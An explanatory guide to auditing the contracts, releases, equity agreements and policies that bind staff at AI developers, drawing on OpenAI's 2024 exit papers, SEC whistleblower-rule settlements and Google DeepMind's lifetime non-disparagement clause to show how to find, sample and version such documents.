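# Collecting and sampling the documents that bind an AI developer's staff

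## Why auditors need more than the standard employment contract

An audit of staff agreements examines the documents that bind an employer's staff. At a company that develops advanced AI, it checks whether staff can report a safety concern to a regulator, or to anyone else the law lets them tell, without breaking a promise or losing money. Staff tend to see problems before outsiders do. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss the letter and point to a gap in the law: ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations, but the risks that worried these employees were not yet illegal.

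An auditor who reads only a company's employment contract can miss restrictions on its staff. A restriction may be in some other document, in wording that the company stopped using two years ago without releasing anyone from it, or in a deal that one person's lawyer negotiated. So the auditor starts from a wider category, the binding document, which means any document, signed or not, that can impose a duty, condition or penalty on a worker.

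### What people sign between joining and leaving

A new employee at an American technology company usually receives an offer letter, which sets out the job and the pay, and an invention and confidentiality agreement, which assigns their inventions to the company and restricts what they may disclose. The company also gives them a handbook and a set of policies. Many employees never sign these, or only tick a box to confirm that they have read them, but the company can still fire them for a breach.

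AI developers often provide a good part of their workers' pay as equity (shares, options or units whose value follows the company's). Each grant has its own agreement and is also subject to a plan document with rules for every holder. Equity normally vests, meaning that the worker comes to own it in steps. For example, a grant of 4,800 units might vest over four years, with 1,200 units vesting on the first anniversary and 100 each month after that. A worker who leaves after 30 months keeps 3,000 units and gives up 1,800. If the company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, those 3,000 units are hard to turn into cash. Their owner may have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or an investor offers to buy shares from staff and sometimes from former staff. The company can therefore have leverage over people years after they leave, through documents they accepted in their first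 week.

A departing worker may be asked to sign a separation agreement, which sets the terms of the departure. Typically the worker gets severance money and gives a release, a promise to give up legal claims. Some separation agreements add a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. If there is a dispute, the two sides may end it with a settlement agreement, often on confidential terms. The sums at stake can be large. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

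### Where restrictions have turned up

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has for years penalised companies over agreements that discourage people from talking to it. Few of the best-known cases concern an ordinary employment contract. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned KBR, an engineering contractor, over a confidentiality statement that witnesses had to sign during internal investigations. In 2023 Activision Blizzard, a games company, agreed to pay $35 million in a settlement that covered its separation agreements, in which departing staff promised to tell the company if a regulator contacted them. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) notes that a unit of JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $18 million in 2024 over agreements with clients. An auditor who asked these companies only for their standard employment contracts would have missed all of these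 documents.

The legal texts are correspondingly broad. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, and gives enforcing a confidentiality agreement as only one example. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on developers of the most advanced models, bars them from making or enforcing a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents employees responsible for critical safety risks from telling the authorities about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the statute. The dangers must be extreme (Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage), but the statute covers a very wide range of documents.

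An unsigned policy can matter as much as a contract. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after examining their contacts with a researcher at an outside safety group. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Whoever is right, an auditor with only their signed contracts might not be able to tell what those rules allowed.

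Old wording matters too, even where nobody enforces it. On Legal Dive's reading of the SEC's record, an employer can break the rule without acting against anyone, because an agreement that discourages people from contacting regulators is enough. Correcting the current form does not help those who signed the previous one. KBR had to make reasonable efforts to contact the American employees who had signed its statement since August 2011, and a company can do that only if it knows who signed which version and when.

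Individual deals are even harder to detect from the standard contract. In July 2024, OpenAI promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees, except for mutual ones, in which the company and the worker each promise not to criticise the other (NDTV, 2024). An auditor can learn how many people hold mutual agreements, and whether those agreements leave them free to speak to a regulator, only by reading the agreements themselves.

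### Population, list and sample

A hypothetical developer had 300 staff five years ago. Since then it has hired 2,300 people and 600 have left, so it now employs 2,000, and its files hold 12,000 signed documents. Software can search all 12,000 for a phrase, but it will miss any document that was never filed, and someone still has to work out how each person's documents affect them in combination. The auditor will therefore want to study some cases closely and draw a conclusion about the rest. Three terms from statistics are useful for this.

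Suppose ten people left this developer in March, and the auditor wants to know whether any of them signed a clause against talking to regulators. The population is everything the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, which here is the exit papers of all ten people. The list, which statisticians call a sampling frame, is the record the auditor picks from. Here it is a spreadsheet from the personnel department with only eight names, because two people left after a dispute and the outside lawyers who handled it kept the papers. The sample is what the auditor picks from the list and reads, such as the exit papers of four people chosen at random.

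The auditor can now miss the clauses in two ways. If two of the eight listed people signed such a clause, a draw of four will miss both of them about 21% of the time, in 15 of the 70 possible draws. The auditor can calculate that risk beforehand and reduce it by reading more files. But if the two people who signed are the two missing from the list, the auditor can read all eight files and find nothing, the same result as at a company with no such clauses. Their absence from the list is probably not bad luck, because people who leave after a dispute are among the most likely to have signed something unusual and to have their papers kept somewhere else.

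### Who can demand the documents

The share of the documents an auditor sees depends a good deal on who the auditor is. Regulators have the most power to obtain them. The SEC often starts with a voluntary request, but once it has issued a formal order of investigation, its staff can subpoena documents, and a court can enforce the subpoena. However, the SEC investigates only possible violations of securities law, and it generally keeps its inquiries confidential, so the public may learn nothing unless it brings a case.

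A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, but a member who writes alone can only ask. Comer (2026), the chairman of the House oversight committee, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about conflicts of interest among the company's directors and officers. He cited a House rule that lets the committee investigate "any matter" at "any time".

An outside auditor hired by the company has only the access granted by the engagement contract, but can use the report as leverage. If the company withholds its settlement agreements, for example, the auditor can disclose a scope limitation (a restriction that kept the auditor from seeing necessary evidence) or decline to give a conclusion.

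Internal auditors usually have a mandate from the board to inspect any record, and they know which systems exist, so they may find more than anyone else. But they are also company employees and have probably signed the agreements they are examining, so outsiders have reason to want a second opinion.

A law firm that the company hires sees what the company gives it. Its advice will generally be covered by privilege, the legal right to withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice from a lawyer. The company then decides whether anyone else reads the findings.

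Researchers have proposed outside audits of frontier AI companies, but as of early December 2026 no AI developer appears to have published an audit of the documents that bind its staff. The public relies on leaked copies and the companies' own descriptions. The closest thing on record to an audit request is a series of demands that whistleblowers and legislators made of one company within six weeks of each other.

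### The 2024 demands for OpenAI's agreements

On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) describes the letter as a follow-up to a formal complaint that Kohn's firm had already filed. According to KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff had to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves confidential, and waive the financial rewards that Congress had provided for whistleblowers. The whistleblowers said people signed such terms to obtain a job, severance or other payments, which implies that the terms appeared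 in more than one kind of document.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce every employment, severance, investor or other agreement containing a nondisclosure clause, according to Law360, which saw the letter. The request is well designed because it selects documents by their content rather than their title, and covers the copies individuals signed as well as the standard forms. But it could miss an equity plan that lets the company cancel a critic's shares, if the plan has no nondisclosure clause. The outcome of the request is not public. An SEC spokesperson would not say whether any such submission existed, and Law360 could not establish at the time whether the agreements, which the whistleblowers sometimes called "prior NDAs", were still in effect.

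Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July, asking for commitments rather than copies of agreements (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would remove other provisions that could punish people for raising concerns publicly, such as a power to exclude them from tender offers. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July with the promise and the exception described above. On tender offers, he repeated that the company would not cancel vested equity. That does not guarantee access to tender offers, because a former employee can keep every share and still have no chance to sell one.

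Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, sent his own letter on 1 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements and, if so, for a copy of the updated versions. OpenAI could have answered that question in full without producing any old agreements. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald, reported that his staff had requested documents on both past and current agreements in conversations with the company in July, and that OpenAI had not yet provided them. Grassley also wanted records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had permitted the disclosure. Few auditors would think to ask for these records, but they are worth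 requesting because they would give some indication of whether staff believed they needed permission.

Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a representative from Massachusetts, sent their letter a week later. They requested the current employee handbook and every earlier version used since January 2022, the notices OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July 2024 about the changes, and the documents it had updated in July. They also asked which document governs if the handbook and an employment agreement conflict. OpenAI had cited the handbook as where it tells employees they may report to any government agency, and that assurance protects them much less if a signed agreement overrides it. Of the three congressional letters, only theirs asked for all earlier versions of a document since a given date, and it did so for the handbook but not for the agreements.

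None of these legislators was using a power to compel. Grassley signed as the ranking member of the Budget Committee, the senior member from the minority party. In August 2024, OpenAI said publicly that it had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents. No reply to Grassley, or to Warren and Trahan, with the agreements attached appears to have become public. A 2025 press release from Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, mentions his letter in its background note but doesn't mention a response.

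Schatz returned to the subject in 2025, in written questions after a Senate hearing, and asked Altman whether it was right to encourage employees to raise concerns about threats to national security. Altman answered that all employees should feel free to raise concerns without fear of reprisal, and that OpenAI makes a "Raising Concerns policy" available to all of them (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). Someone who left in 2022 is no longer an employee and would have to check a separation agreement to find out what still applies.

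## Which documents can bind a member of staff

A former employee might have to check other documents besides a separation agreement, and titles are a poor guide to which ones. In 2022 and 2023 Acadia Healthcare, which runs behavioural health facilities in the United States, signed retention agreements that offered some employees money and changed some of their terms of employment. The SEC's *In the Matter of Acadia Healthcare Company, Inc* (2024) includes retention agreements among 98 documents that made employees give up any reward for helping a government investigation. An auditor who asked only for separation agreements and non-disclosure agreements would have missed the retention agreements.

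The auditor judges whether a document binds a worker by its effect on them, which may be a duty, a condition or a penalty. A duty might be telling the company when a regulator calls, a condition might be signing a form within 60 days to keep one's shares, and a penalty might be repaying severance after criticising the company. Conditions are the easiest to overlook, because the worker is free to refuse and loses only money by refusing. A document that only requires the worker to sign another one later also counts.

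"Worker" here includes job candidates, contractors and everyone who has left. A document counts whether or not a court would uphold it, because few people will pay a lawyer to find out whether a threatening clause is valid, and a doubtful clause can still keep them quiet. Payslips and brochures about dental cover are excluded unless they refer to something that counts.

### From the first interview to the last contract

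The table lists the main kinds of document that can meet this definition, roughly in the order in which a worker comes across them. Companies differ, particularly in who issues each kind.

| Document | Who usually issues it | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate non-disclosure agreement | Recruiters or the hiring team | The candidate signs before or during interviews |
| Offer letter | Recruiters or the personnel department | The candidate signs to accept the job |
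| Invention and confidentiality agreement | Personnel department, on a form from the lawyers | The worker signs on or before the first day |
| Arbitration agreement | Personnel department, on a form from the lawyers | The worker signs, or stays in the job after receiving notice |
| Handbook, codes and policies | Personnel, legal and security teams | The company publishes them; the worker may tick a box |
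| Investigation notice | Company lawyers or outside investigators | The worker signs at an interview, or simply receives an instruction |
| Equity plan | The board | The board adopts it; the worker accepts it along with a grant |
| Equity grant | The team that runs the equity administration system | The worker signs or clicks to accept |
| Agreement of the entity that holds the equity | That entity's manager | The worker becomes a member; someone else may sign for them |
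| Sale-of-equity papers | The company, the buyer or a broker | The seller signs at each sale |
| Exit letter | Personnel department | The company sends it |
| Separation agreement | Personnel department or lawyers | Both sides sign, usually in return for money |
| Release | Personnel department or lawyers | The leaver signs, often by a deadline |
| Settlement agreement | Lawyers, often from an outside firm | Both sides sign to end a dispute |
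| Later consulting contract | Purchasing department or the team that wants the work | The contractor signs |

Candidate agreements and consulting contracts are easy to miss because the people who sign them are not employees at the time. A candidate who doesn't get the job may never appear in the HR system. A researcher who leaves and comes back as a consultant may sign a form that the purchasing department wrote for suppliers.

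An arbitration agreement is a promise to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It doesn't have to forbid anyone to speak, but it usually keeps the dispute out of public view. It is often a paragraph inside another document. Investigators issue confidentiality notices when they interview staff about suspected misconduct and want them to keep the conversation private. Copies of these notices may be in the investigators' case file but not in the worker's personnel file.

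Equity comes with the most documents. Some companies give staff units in a separate entity instead of shares in the employer, and that entity has its own agreement with its members, in addition to the plan and the individual grants. When a holder sells, the buyer or the company will want further documents, which may contain new promises. Staff can also have extra documents because of their rank. For example, the investment firm D. E. Shaw had supplements for its managing directors.

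The hypothetical developer has employed 2,600 people in five years (the original 300 and the 2,300 it hired since), so its 12,000 signed documents average fewer than five per person. That count excludes documents that took effect without the worker's signature, such as the handbook and the equity plan.

### Tracing references through OpenAI's exit papers

Any company will have documents that a general table doesn't include. The auditor finds them by reference tracing, which means reading a document, listing every other document it mentions, obtaining those, and repeating until no new ones appear. The letter and general release that OpenAI (2024) gave to a departing employee are good for practicing this method, though they are out of date because OpenAI began changing its terms in May 2024.

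The letter's subject line is "Notice of Change in Employment Status", and much of it covers final pay, health insurance and the return of laptops. But it also refers to the worker's Unit Grant Agreements and to the agreements of Aestas Management Company, LLC and Aestas, LLC, the two companies through which staff held their equity. According to the letter, section 4 of the grant agreements required a leaver to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. The manager of Aestas Management Company also uses the letter to declare the leaver a "Withdrawn Member", a term whose meaning depends on the two company agreements. The auditor therefore needs four more documents: the release, the grant agreements and the agreements of the two companies. The letter also names Workday, where OpenAI kept staff addresses, and Shareworks, where staff could see their equity, so the auditor knows which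 systems to ask about.

In the release, the worker gives up legal claims against OpenAI and keeps the vested units. The worker also promises in paragraph 14 not to disparage OpenAI to any third party, and paragraph 11 allows OpenAI to recover the equity if it establishes a breach. But paragraph 5 leaves the worker free to give information to state and federal agencies.

The release leads to four further items:

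- Paragraph 12 attaches the invention and confidentiality agreement as an exhibit and keeps it in force.
- The same paragraph preserves the confidentiality terms of an employment agreement.
- Paragraph 2 relies on "limited partnership agreements" for the rule on unvested equity. Aestas, LLC used to be a partnership, according to the letter, so these are probably older agreements that someone will have to dig out.
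- Paragraph 20 adopts the rules of JAMS, a private arbitration provider. An auditor can note that reference and stop there, since JAMS publishes its rules.

Paragraph 11 refers to non-competition obligations "set forth in this Agreement", but none of the 19 paragraphs before the arbitration clause contains any, and two of those paragraphs are deliberately blank. Perhaps an earlier version of the form had such a clause, which is a reason to ask for earlier versions.

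Under section 7.5(c) of the agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), dated 10 April 2023, a withdrawn member who did not deliver a general release within 60 days lost every unit, including the vested ones. The worker in the earlier example, who left with 3,000 vested units, would have lost them all and had to return any payments received on them since leaving. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The section excludes a few of the leaver's rights, such as indemnification, from the release, but it does not stop the company from adding other promises to the form.

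Other sections gave the company power over the units of people who did sign. The company could redeem a former employee's units at fair market value whenever it chose (section 7.8(g)), and the manager decided who could sell in a tender offer (section 7.9).

Altman signed this agreement for the members on behalf of OpenAI GP, LLC, which had authority to sign for them as their attorney-in-fact. Staff did not sign it individually, so a search for documents with a particular worker's signature would miss it. The auditor should also ask for whatever document gave OpenAI GP that authority.

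The letter describes the leaver's units as units in Aestas Management Company. The release rule in the Aestas, LLC agreement applied to those units through that company, in a manner consistent with the company's own agreement. So the auditor also has to read the company's agreement, then the grant agreements, and continue until a full round of reading adds no new documents.

An auditor with only the employment contract would not have seen the disparagement paragraph or the rule that cancelled units, because they are in other documents. Even those documents can mislead someone who reads only one of them. Section 7.5(c) calls only for a release of legal claims and does not mention criticism. The release looks like an ordinary exchange, in which the worker signs and receives something of value. An auditor would have to read both to see that the worker had already earned the units and would lose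 them by refusing to promise, with no end date, not to disparage the company.

In 2024, OpenAI dropped most of the non-disparagement promises and said it would not cancel vested equity. Neither step by itself affects the power to redeem units, so an auditor would still want the current text of the company agreements.

Reference tracing finds only documents that other documents mention. Neither the letter nor the first 19 paragraphs of the release mentions an employee handbook, for example, although OpenAI has one.

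### How the SEC came to look beyond employment agreements

The SEC's enforcement record points to other documents worth checking. In 2016 the SEC's examiners, who inspect investment advisers and brokers, issued a risk alert about Rule 21F-17. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Examiners Focus on Investment Adviser and Broker-Dealer Compliance With Whistleblower Rules* (2016), the documents they were reviewing included compliance manuals, codes of ethics, employment agreements and severance agreements. Staff may never sign a compliance manual or a code of ethics.

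Those four kinds do not include the witness statement in the KBR case, which was the SEC's first under the rule and came a year earlier. In the statement, KBR warned witnesses that they could be disciplined or fired if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) reports that KBR paid $130,000, although the agency knew of no one whom KBR had stopped from coming forward. The head of the SEC's whistleblower office urged other employers to review "existing and historical agreements".

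*Recent Expansion of SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Enforcement* (Aderton, Littman and Rubin, 2024) reports that more than 20 further cases followed. In September 2023 the SEC settled with Monolith Resources, a privately held technology company, over its separation agreements. A developer therefore cannot assume that being privately held exempts it from the rule.

On 9 September 2024 the SEC announced settlements with seven companies, and two of these cases were the first to cover consulting agreements. The SEC's *In the Matter of AppFolio, Inc* (2024) concerns a property software company whose contractors could disclose confidential information to the government only when legally required, and only after warning the company. The SEC's *In the Matter of TransUnion* (2024) describes similar terms at a credit reporting company and also covers transaction incentive agreements, which reward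 senior staff after a business deal that affects their jobs. The SEC's *In the Matter of LSB Industries, Inc* (2024) concerns a chemicals manufacturer, where some of the agreements promised employees money if control of the company changed hands.

Summaries of these cases can mislead. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* refers at one point to two consulting agreements, but according to the orders, there were 71 at two companies. The figures for Acadia and these three companies follow.

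| Company | Agreements that the SEC objected to | Total | Penalty | Penalty per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acadia Healthcare | 98 employment, separation, retention and settlement agreements; 56 more separation and settlement agreements | 154 | $1,386,000 | $9,000 |
| AppFolio | 68 consulting, 2 employment, 1 settlement | 71 | $692,250 | $9,750 |
| TransUnion | 29 release, severance and transaction incentive agreements; 3 consulting | 32 | $312,000 | $9,750 |
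| LSB Industries | 16 release, employment, severance and change-in-control agreements | 16 | $156,000 | $9,750 |

Ceresney, June and Riewe, in *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC’s Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments*, thought that the penalties largely followed the number of agreements, and the figures support this. Three companies paid exactly $9,750 per agreement. Acadia paid $9,000, possibly because it had started to correct its forms before the SEC contacted it. The orders give no formula, but the SEC was evidently counting the agreements that individual people had entered into, so a company that gives an auditor only its half-dozen standard forms has not provided the documents the SEC would count.

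The totals also include agreements that mattered because they required the worker to sign another document later. AppFolio's two employment agreements, from 2021 and 2023, required the employee to sign a general release after leaving, and the release contained the waiver of rewards. TransUnion and LSB had agreements that worked the same way. A current employee's files will contain no signed release, so the auditor has to notice the agreement's reference to it and ask for the form.

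Davis Polk adds that consulting agreements deserve a close look because the in-house lawyers who review them are often not the ones who review employment agreements, and may not know about the whistleblower rule.

All of these cases settled without the companies admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reading of its rule. Many safety concerns also fall outside the rule. The cases still give an auditor at an AI developer good evidence of where restrictions turn up, and the same forms would bind an engineer with a safety concern.

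According to the SEC's *In the Matter of GQG Partners LLC* (2024), twelve candidates for jobs at GQG, an investment firm, signed a non-disclosure agreement between November 2020 and September 2023. It barred them from telling anyone, including government agencies, that they had confidential information about the firm. Those who joined then signed an employee agreement that expressly allowed reports to the SEC, but the earlier agreement could still apply. In some copies, its "appropriate provisions" survived the signing of the new one. In the rest, it prevailed over any later confidentiality terms that were not stricter. The SEC concluded that a candidate could reasonably have thought the permission to report did not apply. An auditor who read only the employee agreement would have seen that permission but missed the earlier restriction.

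GQG also settled with a former employee whose lawyer had told the firm that a report to the SEC was coming. The settlement agreement required the employee to state that they knew of nothing that would justify a government investigation. None of the firm's other separation and release agreements from the period contained that provision. GQG paid $500,000 over the two matters.

### Borderline cases

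An unsigned handbook binds staff if the company can discipline them for breaking it, which it nearly always can. Ceresney and colleagues advise companies to review handbooks, codes of conduct and training materials, although the September 2024 orders concerned agreements. The auditor also needs the handbook because it may contain protections for staff. GQG's compliance manual gave employees the right to report directly to the SEC, and the conflict between that right and the candidate agreement was part of the SEC's case.

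New staff often accept a policy by clicking a button. The auditor can include the policy without deciding whether the click amounts to a signature, which is a question for lawyers. Obtaining the text that was on the screen that day and the log of who clicked takes more care. The policy now on the company's intranet may be a later version.

A manager who warns an engineer that talking to a regulator would end the engineer's career may well break the SEC's rule, which covers "any action to impede". But an oral warning is not a document, so it falls outside the population. A follow-up email from the manager counts, as does a slide or script that sets out the rule or the threat for staff. An auditor who hears of a purely oral warning should record it separately, since a search of the files won't find it.

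Some people who work in a developer's offices have a contract only with a staffing agency. Their confidentiality agreement with the agency counts because it binds them, even though the developer is not a party to it and may not have a copy. The first document to ask for is the developer's own contract with the agency. It may require the agency to obtain certain promises from its workers, in which case the auditor will know what to expect in the agency's confidentiality form.

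A contract that has ended can still bind someone through a clause that survives it. GQG's candidate agreements typically ran for three years from the last receipt of confidential information or the end of all the person's service agreements, whichever was later. Suppose a candidate signed one in March 2021, joined in June and left on 31 May 2024. The agreement would have lasted until 31 May 2027, more than six years after the interviews. An auditor who discards every contract past its apparent end date will lose documents like this, so the test has to be whether any duty in the contract is still in force.

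The last case is an email in which a company promises former staff that it will not enforce their non-disparagement clauses. The email is not a binding document because it imposes no obligations on its recipients. But it changes what one of their agreements means in practice, so the auditor should file it with that agreement and note who received it. Its legal force may be uncertain. Under paragraph 19 of OpenAI's 2024 release, only a writing signed by both sides could amend the agreement, and waiving one provision did not waive any other. A worker who relied on an email from the company alone might still have a defence, but a lawyer would have to judge that. GQG's approach in August 2024 was clearer: it sent its twelve candidates notices that ended their agreements immediately.

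## Templates, their versions and the copies people signed

When GQG ended its candidate agreements, it had only twelve people to notify. At a company with thousands of signed documents, the auditor first has to work out which wording applies to whom. "The agreement" can mean a template, a version of that template or a copy someone signed, and the auditor can learn different things from each.

A template is the standard form a company uses to produce individual agreements. Current templates show what the company offers new hires and leavers. A version is the text of a template as the company used it between two dates, so it shows what someone would have received on, say, 1 March 2024. A signed copy is the agreement one person signed, including any changes the company made for them, and is the best evidence of what binds them.

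The numbers of templates, versions and signed copies can differ widely. The hypothetical developer might have one release template that its lawyers have rewritten three times, making four versions, and several hundred former staff who each signed one of them.

### CBRE's 300 templates and 884 signers

CBRE, a commercial real estate company, had to deal with both its templates and its signed copies. According to the SEC (2023), between 2011 and 2022 CBRE gave separation pay only to employees who signed a release stating that they had not filed a complaint against it with any federal agency. An employee who had already filed a complaint with the SEC could not truthfully sign, and so stood to lose the money.

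Davis Polk notes that CBRE added a carve-out to its release in 2015, stating what the agreement was not intended to prohibit. The change did not satisfy the SEC, but an auditor would still need both versions, because someone who left in 2013 signed a release without the carve-out.

Within about a month of learning of the investigation, CBRE revised all versions of its American release. It also began auditing similar agreements worldwide, reviewing about 300 templates that its affiliates used in 54 countries, according to the SEC's order as quoted in the Texas Lawbook. The law firm Willkie adds that CBRE revised its global policy documents and its Standards of Business Conduct.

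According to the order, at least 884 employees signed the release in 2021 and 2022, at a company with more than 35,000 employees in the United States (NJBIZ's *SEC settles with CBRE over whistleblower protection rule*). CBRE contacted more than 800 signers to explain that they could talk to the SEC. It paid $375,000 without admitting or denying the findings. That is about $424 per signature, far below the $9,000 or more per agreement in the September 2024 cases, so the SEC hasn't applied a single rate.

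Neither count could have replaced the other. By reviewing 300 templates, CBRE could find similar wording in countries where nobody had complained, but the number of templates didn't show how many people the American release had bound. The 884 signatures show how many people had recently been given a reason to hesitate before calling the SEC, and CBRE needed the signers' names to write to them. All of those signatures were on the American release, so they couldn't help CBRE find problems elsewhere.

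Neither figure includes the people who signed between 2011 and 2020. If employees signed at the same rate throughout, the total would be more than 5,000, though that is only a rough guess. The number CBRE contacted is close to the number who signed in the last two years, so earlier signers may never have heard about the correction. An auditor should ask for the signers of every version.

### Building a version register

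A version register is a table with one row for each version of each document. Each row lists the document type, the legal entity that issues it, the country, the first and last dates of use, the passages that changed, who approved the text and how many people signed it. The register includes the legal entity because a parent company and its subsidiary may use different forms with the same title, and the approver because that person may be able to explain why a passage changed.

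Suppose the hypothetical developer's audit takes place in December 2026, and each of the 2,600 people the developer has employed in the past five years signed one invention and confidentiality agreement. The register for that document type might look like this.

| Version | Legal entity and country | First and last signature | Changed passages | Approver | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-1 | Parent company, United States | Before December 2021 to August 2023 | Earliest text found; no exception for reports to regulators | Not recorded | 900 |
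| US-2 | Parent company, United States | July 2023 to January 2026 | Adds an exception for reports to the SEC | General counsel | 900 |
| US-3 | Parent company, United States | January 2026 to now | Extends the exception to all government agencies | General counsel | 500 |
| UK-1 | Subsidiary, United Kingdom | September 2022 to now | Adapts US-1 to English law; still has no exception | Outside law firm | 280 |

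An auditor who asked for the current templates would receive US-3 and UK-1, which cover 780 of the 2,600 people, or 30%. Another 1,800 signed US-1 or US-2. The British form still lacks an exception that the developer added to the American one in 2023. A company often corrects its forms at different times, as D. E. Shaw did.

The dates in the table come from signatures, because an old template can stay in use after its replacement is approved. The developer's lawyers approved US-2 in June 2023, but one recruiter had saved a copy of US-1 and kept sending it until August. For part of that summer, new hires received different agreements depending on which recruiter they dealt with, so a start date alone doesn't show which version someone signed.

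The auditor can fill in the register from several sources. A contract-management system, the database in which lawyers keep forms and agreements, will often show who approved a text and when. An e-signature system is usually better for finding out when a template was used and how many people signed it. Someone may have overwritten the template stored there, but the completed copies should preserve the wording people saw. The e-signature system won't include anything that people signed on paper or through an outside law firm's account.

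File histories on a shared drive can show who changed a passage and when. They also contain drafts that nobody used, so before adding a version to the register, the auditor should look for evidence that the company sent it to at least one person. Outside lawyers who wrote the forms may still have old versions that the company deleted. The auditor can also check footers, because if a form is marked "Rev. 4" and the register has only three versions, at least one may be missing.

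For handbooks and other unsigned documents, the rows should give the number of people each version applied to and the dates the company published and replaced it.

### Comparing signed copies with known versions

A register built from company records contains only the versions somebody recorded. The auditor can look for unrecorded versions by comparing the signed copies with the register.

Software first extracts the text of each copy, using character recognition for scans. It then blanks out the parts that should differ, such as names, dates and job titles, and groups the copies whose remaining text is identical. The auditor compares each group with the versions in the register and reads any copies that match none of them.

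At the hypothetical developer, 2,580 copies match one of the four versions and 20 match none. Thirteen of the 20 share the same text and name the employer as a start-up that the developer bought in 2024. They came from a template that nobody had listed, so the auditor gives it its own row. Five others match US-2 except for one clause, which is different in each, probably because individuals negotiated changes. If all five had the same change, a special version for senior staff would be more likely. The last two are poor scans of US-1, which brings its total to 902. Templates that appear in only one or two copies can help the auditor estimate how many templates they haven't seen.

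Letting software accept any copy that is nearly identical to a known version saves time but is risky, as a common measure of similarity shows. The measure is the number of runs of five consecutive words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

Software that compares texts by their five-word runs can rate two forms as nearly identical even when one lacks the worker's most important protection. A 3,000-word form in which no run repeats has 2,996 runs. Deleting a 25-word sentence that lets staff talk to regulators removes 29 of those runs and creates 4 new ones where the remaining text joins. The two versions share 2,967 of 3,000 distinct runs, so the software reports a similarity of 98.9%.

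A cut-off strict enough to reject a copy with an inserted "not" would also reject a copy in which a scanner misread one word. With the "not" inserted, the two texts share 2,992 runs out of 3,001, or 99.70%. With the misread word, they share 2,991 out of 3,001, or 99.67%. The score helps find the version a copy came from, but a person still has to read the differences.

### The lifetime ban in Google DeepMind's UK contracts

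In autumn 2026, staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made such a comparison by hand. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on AI for electricity grids, had resigned in protest at Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, and that she had decided to disregard it (Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026)). Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026).

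The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post had reviewed one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The two described an internal discussion of the clause that dozens of employees joined. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many staff had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job.

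A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). A spokesperson told the Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*). Google had also changed its contracts for new hires, but not the ones already signed. Staff wanted Google to change those too, so that they would not have to rely on an assurance.

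Accounts of Google's new contracts differ. The A.V. Club describes Google as removing the whole restriction. Radar Digital reports that Google removed only the part that applied after employment ended, and International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) also describes the change as ending restrictions after employment. If the narrower account is right, new employees might still be unable to criticise Google publicly while they work there. An auditor would need the text of the new contract to know which account is right.

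In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) wrote on 1 December that the company was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively, but did not name a source. As of early December, Google does not appear to have announced such a change. If it makes one, each amendment will need its own row in the register, with a count of the people it covers.

An auditor who read only the current template in November would have found no lifetime ban, although people who had signed the previous version still had one in their contracts. Neither the number of these people nor the date when Google first used the clause is public. Steinhorn puts the London office at about 1,200 staff, but some may have signed other versions, and the figure does not include former employees. Liguori joined in May 2023, so if the contract she signed then contained the clause, that version is at least that old.

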